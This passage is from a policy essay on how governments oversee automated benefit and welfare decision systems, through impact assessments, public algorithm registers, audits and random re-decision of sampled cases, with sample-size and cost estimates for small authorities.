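*AI Governance on the Ground* (2024), by the research group World Privacy Forum, reports that departments had published just 22 assessments by August 2024, nearly half of them concerning immigration. Many federal systems need no assessment because they do not make or support decisions about people, so the low number does not prove widespread noncompliance. But a benefit claimant in 2024 would have found few assessments to read.

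### European and American rules

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires public bodies to assess how most high-risk systems will affect fundamental rights before first using them. The agency must describe how and how often it will use the system, which groups the system may affect, and how it could harm them. It must also describe how staff will oversee the system and what the agency will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. It then notifies the market surveillance authority. For benefit systems, the duty begins in December 2027.

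This assessment has no score or levels, so an agency cannot reduce its duties by scoring five points lower. But nobody has to approve the assessment, and the authority that receives the result may have too few specialists to read it closely. The Act also does not require review by an independent expert, whereas Canada's directive does from Level II. An agency can reuse an earlier assessment in similar cases, which saves a small agency a lot of work but may carry over someone else's mistakes.

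American federal agencies have stricter duties on paper. In April 2025 the White House budget office, OMB, told them to apply minimum safeguards to "high-impact" AI within a year or safely stop using it. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights or safety, with or without human oversight. Agencies must test such systems before using them and assess their impact. An agency that cannot see the code or the data must find another way to test, for example by submitting cases to the system and examining the answers.

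An agency can avoid the safeguards in three ways. Its chief AI officer can waive a safeguard that would increase overall risk or unacceptably obstruct critical work. Small, temporary pilots are exempt under certain conditions. Officials can also decide that a system on the list of presumed high-impact uses does not meet the definition. The agency must publish a summary of each such decision and each waiver, so outsiders can at least see how often it uses them.

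The deadline passed on 3 April 2026, and the news site FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done. *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes very uneven results. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in all the compliance fields for 90 high-impact systems and withdrew four others from use. NASA told FedScoop that its one high-impact system had proper safeguards, but its inventory showed that nobody had completed the independent review. The State Department's entries for two systems had no information about appeals.

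The Department of Energy reclassified two systems as not high-impact, which exempted them. Both were versions of Microsoft's Copilot, a general office assistant, so this may well have been correct. More worryingly, five departments, including Homeland Security, Justice, and Health and Human Services, had published no update and did not answer FedScoop. The evidence on the other agencies is mostly their own statements, and an agency can complete a field even if the test behind its answer was poor.

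The 2025 rules also removed two protections that claimants need. Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026) point out in *Between Niti and Nyaya* that agencies no longer have to tell people about AI or let them opt out, although the rules kept the inventories, human oversight and appeals.

These rules bind only federal agencies, although states run Medicaid and unemployment insurance. Gaikwad and colleagues examined 49 documents on AI governance from 19 states and interviewed nine members of North Carolina's AI council. North Carolina already requires its agencies to keep track of their systems, but rules that would let people challenge an AI-assisted decision are still advisory. Its framework also directs agencies to notify people whom AI may affect, but states that it creates no enforceable right. The researchers call this approach "visibility-first governance" and warn that the public may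 come to trust the state's AI before anyone can contest it. The state's plan assigns an official and a date to each missing protection, so the state may still add them.

### Public registers

An algorithm register is a public list of the automated systems that public bodies use. In principle, it lets a claimant or journalist find out that a system is in use without filing a lawsuit.

Canada published its first federal register in November 2025. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, analysed all 409 entries. The entries came from 42 organisations, although the government has more than 200 departments and agencies. About 86 per cent of the systems were for internal use, such as searching documents or transcribing meetings, and 44 per cent were still in development. Nearly a quarter of the entries did not specify the data the system used.

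Each entry names the system, its purpose, its developer and its main users, among other details. The fields the researchers describe include neither an error rate nor a way to appeal. Entries rarely mention how staff learn to use a system or recognise its failures, and many do not mention that it can be wrong. The researchers conclude that the register offers "visibility without contestability". For example, a traveller can learn that the border agency's name-matching tool draws on 28 banks of personal data, but not whether the tool confused them with someone else.

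The study examined the register's entries but did not check them against the systems themselves. According to the OECD, the government built this first version from existing sources, including published assessments and answers to parliamentary questions, so it may have the same gaps. The government describes the register as an early version for gathering feedback and could easily add an appeals field.

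Britain, by contrast, has a demanding template but few entries. Its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard includes fields for how well a model performs and how people can have a decision reviewed. The standard became compulsory for central government departments in 2024, but by January 2025 the register held only 33 records, according to the Public Accounts Committee. Local councils, which decide on housing and social care, do not have to take part. The charity Public Law Project has compiled its own list of government systems, partly through freedom of information requests.

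Dutch registers are older, and researchers have tested one of them on people who might use it. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026), eight people from a Dutch city's administration, ombudsmen's offices and civil society groups tried to map Avola, a welfare system that applies the eligibility rules before a caseworker decides. The city's register entry for Avola is unusually complete. It lists the data, the relevant laws, the caseworker's role, the complaints procedure and the assessments the city has done.

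The participants still identified risks that the entry did not reveal, such as declining performance and people being unable to contest a wrong refusal. They were specialists and had been prepared by earlier stages of the study, so an ordinary claimant would probably learn less from the same entry. Rotterdam's auditors found in 2024 that it was unclear whom the city's register was meant to inform.

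De Troya and colleagues cite critics who want registers written for ombudsmen and advocacy groups instead of the general public. This makes sense, because advisers need to understand the system as a whole, not just the one decision that usually concerns a claimant. Registers also seem to help agencies, since officials must find out which systems they run before they can publish a list.

An auditor without technical skill can easily check the accuracy of a register. They can take 50 software contracts at random from the agency's payment records, ask the staff who use each product what it does, and see whether the relevant ones appear in the register. This would catch omissions like those in the American tax agency's inventory. It would miss free tools, as well as features that a supplier adds to an existing product.

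### Government auditors

The Netherlands Court of Audit, which examines public spending and administration, has gone further than most auditors by inspecting algorithms in use. It first published a framework of questions about responsibility, the model and its data, privacy, ethics, and ordinary IT controls such as passwords. *An Audit of 9 Algorithms Used by the Dutch Government* (2022) applied these questions to nine systems. Only three met all the basic requirements. The other six exposed the government to risks such as bias, unauthorised access and poor control over the algorithms' performance.

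Many of these questions concern management, so an auditor does not need to understand the model to ask who is responsible for it or who can change it. Questions about bias need a specialist, but one specialist can serve many audits. The court published its framework for others to use, so a city auditor does not have to invent one. Nine systems chosen by auditors are too few to show how common such faults are.

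The court later surveyed 70 central government organisations for *Focus on AI in Central Government* (2024). They reported 433 AI systems, some of them experimental. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems they were using, and only about 5 per cent of the systems were in the national algorithm register. Any audit office could run such a survey, though the organisations may have forgotten some systems or chosen not to mention them.

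More recent American audits have mostly examined rules and procedures. GAO reviewed whether OMB's guidance covers the privacy risks of AI, and recommended more advice on how to evaluate and audit models, according to ExecutiveGov. Biometric Update's *GAO warns federal AI procurement is repeating the same mistakes* reports that GAO also found four large agencies were not systematically recording what they learned from buying AI. Both problems are worth fixing, but a claimant could not learn from either audit how often a particular system is wrong.

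### Deciding a sample again

Institutions with limited technical expertise can check an automated system through random re-decision. Trained caseworkers take a random sample of finished cases and decide each one again from the original documents, without seeing the software's output or the earlier decision. Someone then compares the new decisions with the earlier ones, and a senior colleague examines every disagreement, because sometimes the caseworker will have made the mistake.

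The smallest useful sample only tries to find out whether there is a serious problem. If a share *p* of all decisions is wrong, then:

chance of finding no errors in *n* cases = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 5 per cent of decisions are wrong, the chance that a random sample of 59 cases contains no errors is 0.95 multiplied by itself 59 times, or just under 0.05. The agency therefore has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one error. If only 1 per cent are wrong, it needs 299 cases for the same chance.

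| What the agency wants to know | Cases | Hours, at 30 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| Is there an error, if 5% of decisions are wrong? | 59 | 30 |
| Is there an error, if 1% are wrong? | 299 | 150 |
| What is the error rate, within 5 percentage points? | 385 | 193 |
| Do two groups differ, if 10% of decisions are wrong in one and 15% in the other? | 680 in each | 680 |

If an agency finds one error in 59 cases, the true error rate could be anywhere from well under 1 per cent to about 9 per cent. The agency should find out what caused the error, since a misread rule could affect thousands of people and a typing mistake only one. Failing the system for any error would be too strict, because a system that is wrong in only 1 per cent of cases would fail the 59-case test about 45 per cent of the time.

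The figure of 385 cases assumes that half of all decisions are wrong, which is the error rate that requires the largest sample. If the true error rate is about 10 per cent, 385 cases will estimate it within about 3 points. Comparing groups requires far more cases. With 680 in each group, the agency has an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. With 100 in each, it would miss the difference about four times out of five, and might then announce that it had found no evidence of discrimination.

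The agency should sample refusals and awards separately, because a single random sample may contain too few of the decisions that matter. If the software refuses 2 per cent of claims, a random sample of 385 decisions will contain only about eight refusals.

Benefit agencies have long done similar work. American states re-examine random samples of food aid cases to measure payment errors, and check refusals separately. So the method does not depend on a supplier's cooperation or on a new profession of algorithm auditors.

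### What a sample misses

Caseworkers who review the software's decisions may repeat its mistakes. If the agency's manual had told staff to average people's income, reviewers following it would have agreed with Robodebt almost every time. Reviewers should therefore work from the law rather than the manual, with an independent lawyer to settle unclear rules. They are also limited to what is in the file, unless the agency lets them telephone people. If a claimant never got the chance to explain a deposit, a second caseworker working only from the file will probably count it as income too.

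The sample leaves out people who gave up before making a claim, and it includes very few people from small groups. If 1 per cent of claimants are deaf, a sample of 385 will include about four of them. A sample also does not show how the system will perform next month, when the supplier may have changed the software.

Risk scores need a different test, because a caseworker cannot look up the right score. The agency can instead investigate a random sample of people the model flagged and another of people it did not, without telling the investigators which is which. For the fraud model that flagged 575 of 10,000 claimants, investigating 300 flagged people would uncover about 42 cases of fraud, while investigating 300 unflagged people would probably uncover one or none. The agency would learn that the model does find fraud, but that about six in seven of the people it flags are honest. Because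 this test involves investigating 300 people the agency has no reason to suspect, the checks should be brief and payments should continue.

A current language model could decide every case again for much less than it would cost to have staff do it. Suppose it disagrees with the original software in 150 of 2,000 cases. Caseworkers could examine those 150, plus a random 59 of the other 1,850 to check for mistakes that both programs make. The random cases matter most if one company supplies both programs. This approach would concentrate staff time where errors are more likely, though the agency would need a secure system for the files.

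### What a small authority can afford

A small authority needs to review nearly as many cases as a large one to estimate its error rate, because the required sample size depends very little on the number of decisions. An agency that makes a million decisions a year needs a sample of 385 to estimate the rate within 5 percentage points. An authority that makes 2,000 needs about 323, almost a sixth of its caseload, and comparing two groups properly could require reviewing most of its cases.

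The figures below are rough assumptions for an authority of that size.

| Method | Cost | What it is likely to reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Register entry | 10 staff hours | Little by itself, but outsiders can ask questions |
| Impact assessment by five staff over two days | 75 staff hours | Missing safeguards or legal authority |
| Outside expert for five days | £4,000 | Weak tests and some design faults |
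| Council approval | 60 staff hours and some delay | Objections from residents and advisers |
| Re-deciding 59 cases | 30 staff hours | Frequent errors |
| Re-deciding 323 cases | About 160 staff hours | The approximate error rate |

The 59-case test is the best place to start. It takes about four days' work, and the authority can run it on closed cases before buying the software. The authority can then include the result, which people without technical training can understand, in its register entry and in the report to the council. It should repeat the test after every significant update.

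The next step is an impact assessment, mainly because somebody then has to ask whether the law allows the system and what happens when it fails. The World Privacy Forum reports that Canadian officials say mixed teams do these assessments better. In a small authority, a caseworker, a lawyer and the contract manager would be a good start. An outside expert is most valuable for statistical models, where the authority's own staff can't judge the supplier's tests.

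Authorities that use the same software under the same rules can also pool their samples. If ten of them each re-decided 136 cases, they would have the 1,360 needed to compare two groups. A shared testing team could design the sample and analyse the results. However, the authorities would have to agree on what counts as an error, and a bad result at one authority can be missed in the pooled figure.

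### Simpler rules or no automation

An authority can also reduce the need for supervision by choosing a system that is easier to check. Landau and colleagues recommend that designers always consider not using an advanced system at all.

Suppose the authority has 1,000 claimants, 10 of whom are committing fraud. A statistical model catches 8 of them and wrongly flags about 50 honest people. A simple rule, which flags anyone whose employer reports wages they did not declare, catches 6 and wrongly flags 20. If each fraud costs £2,000 a year, the model saves £4,000 a year more than the rule, about the price of one expert review. The authority should use the simple rule, because that saving does not justify putting about 30 more honest people under suspicion.

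For an agency a hundred times larger, the model saves an extra £400,000, while an expert review costs about the same. The financial case for the model is then strong, but an additional 3,000 honest people come under suspicion. Even with better technical supervision, the agency would still have to decide whether the savings justify that.

Simple rules are not always fair. The Robodebt scheme needed only division to calculate debts, yet it took hundreds of millions of dollars from people. Simplicity makes a mistake easier to find, but the agency still has to look for it and act on it. A crude rule can also be harsher than a good model, for example by stopping a disabled person's payments after one missed appointment.

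Leaving every decision to staff has drawbacks too. Staff decide similar cases differently, and slow decisions hurt claimants who are waiting for money. Green accepts evidence that algorithms can make some predictions more accurately and consistently than officials. An authority considering automation should therefore re-decide a sample of its staff's decisions as well. If staff get 12 per cent wrong and the software 8 per cent, rejecting the software would mean 40 more wrong decisions in every thousand. Rejecting it could still be the better choice if its mistakes do more harm or are harder to correct.

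Landau and colleagues also want every system to have an "off-ramp", so that an agency can stop using it if people turn out to be unable to contest its decisions. They acknowledge that this is very hard once an agency has spent a lot of money. It is even harder if the caseworkers who could decide cases by hand have left. Keeping a few such caseworkers to re-decide a sample of cases every year would ensure that the agency still has people who know how to do the work.
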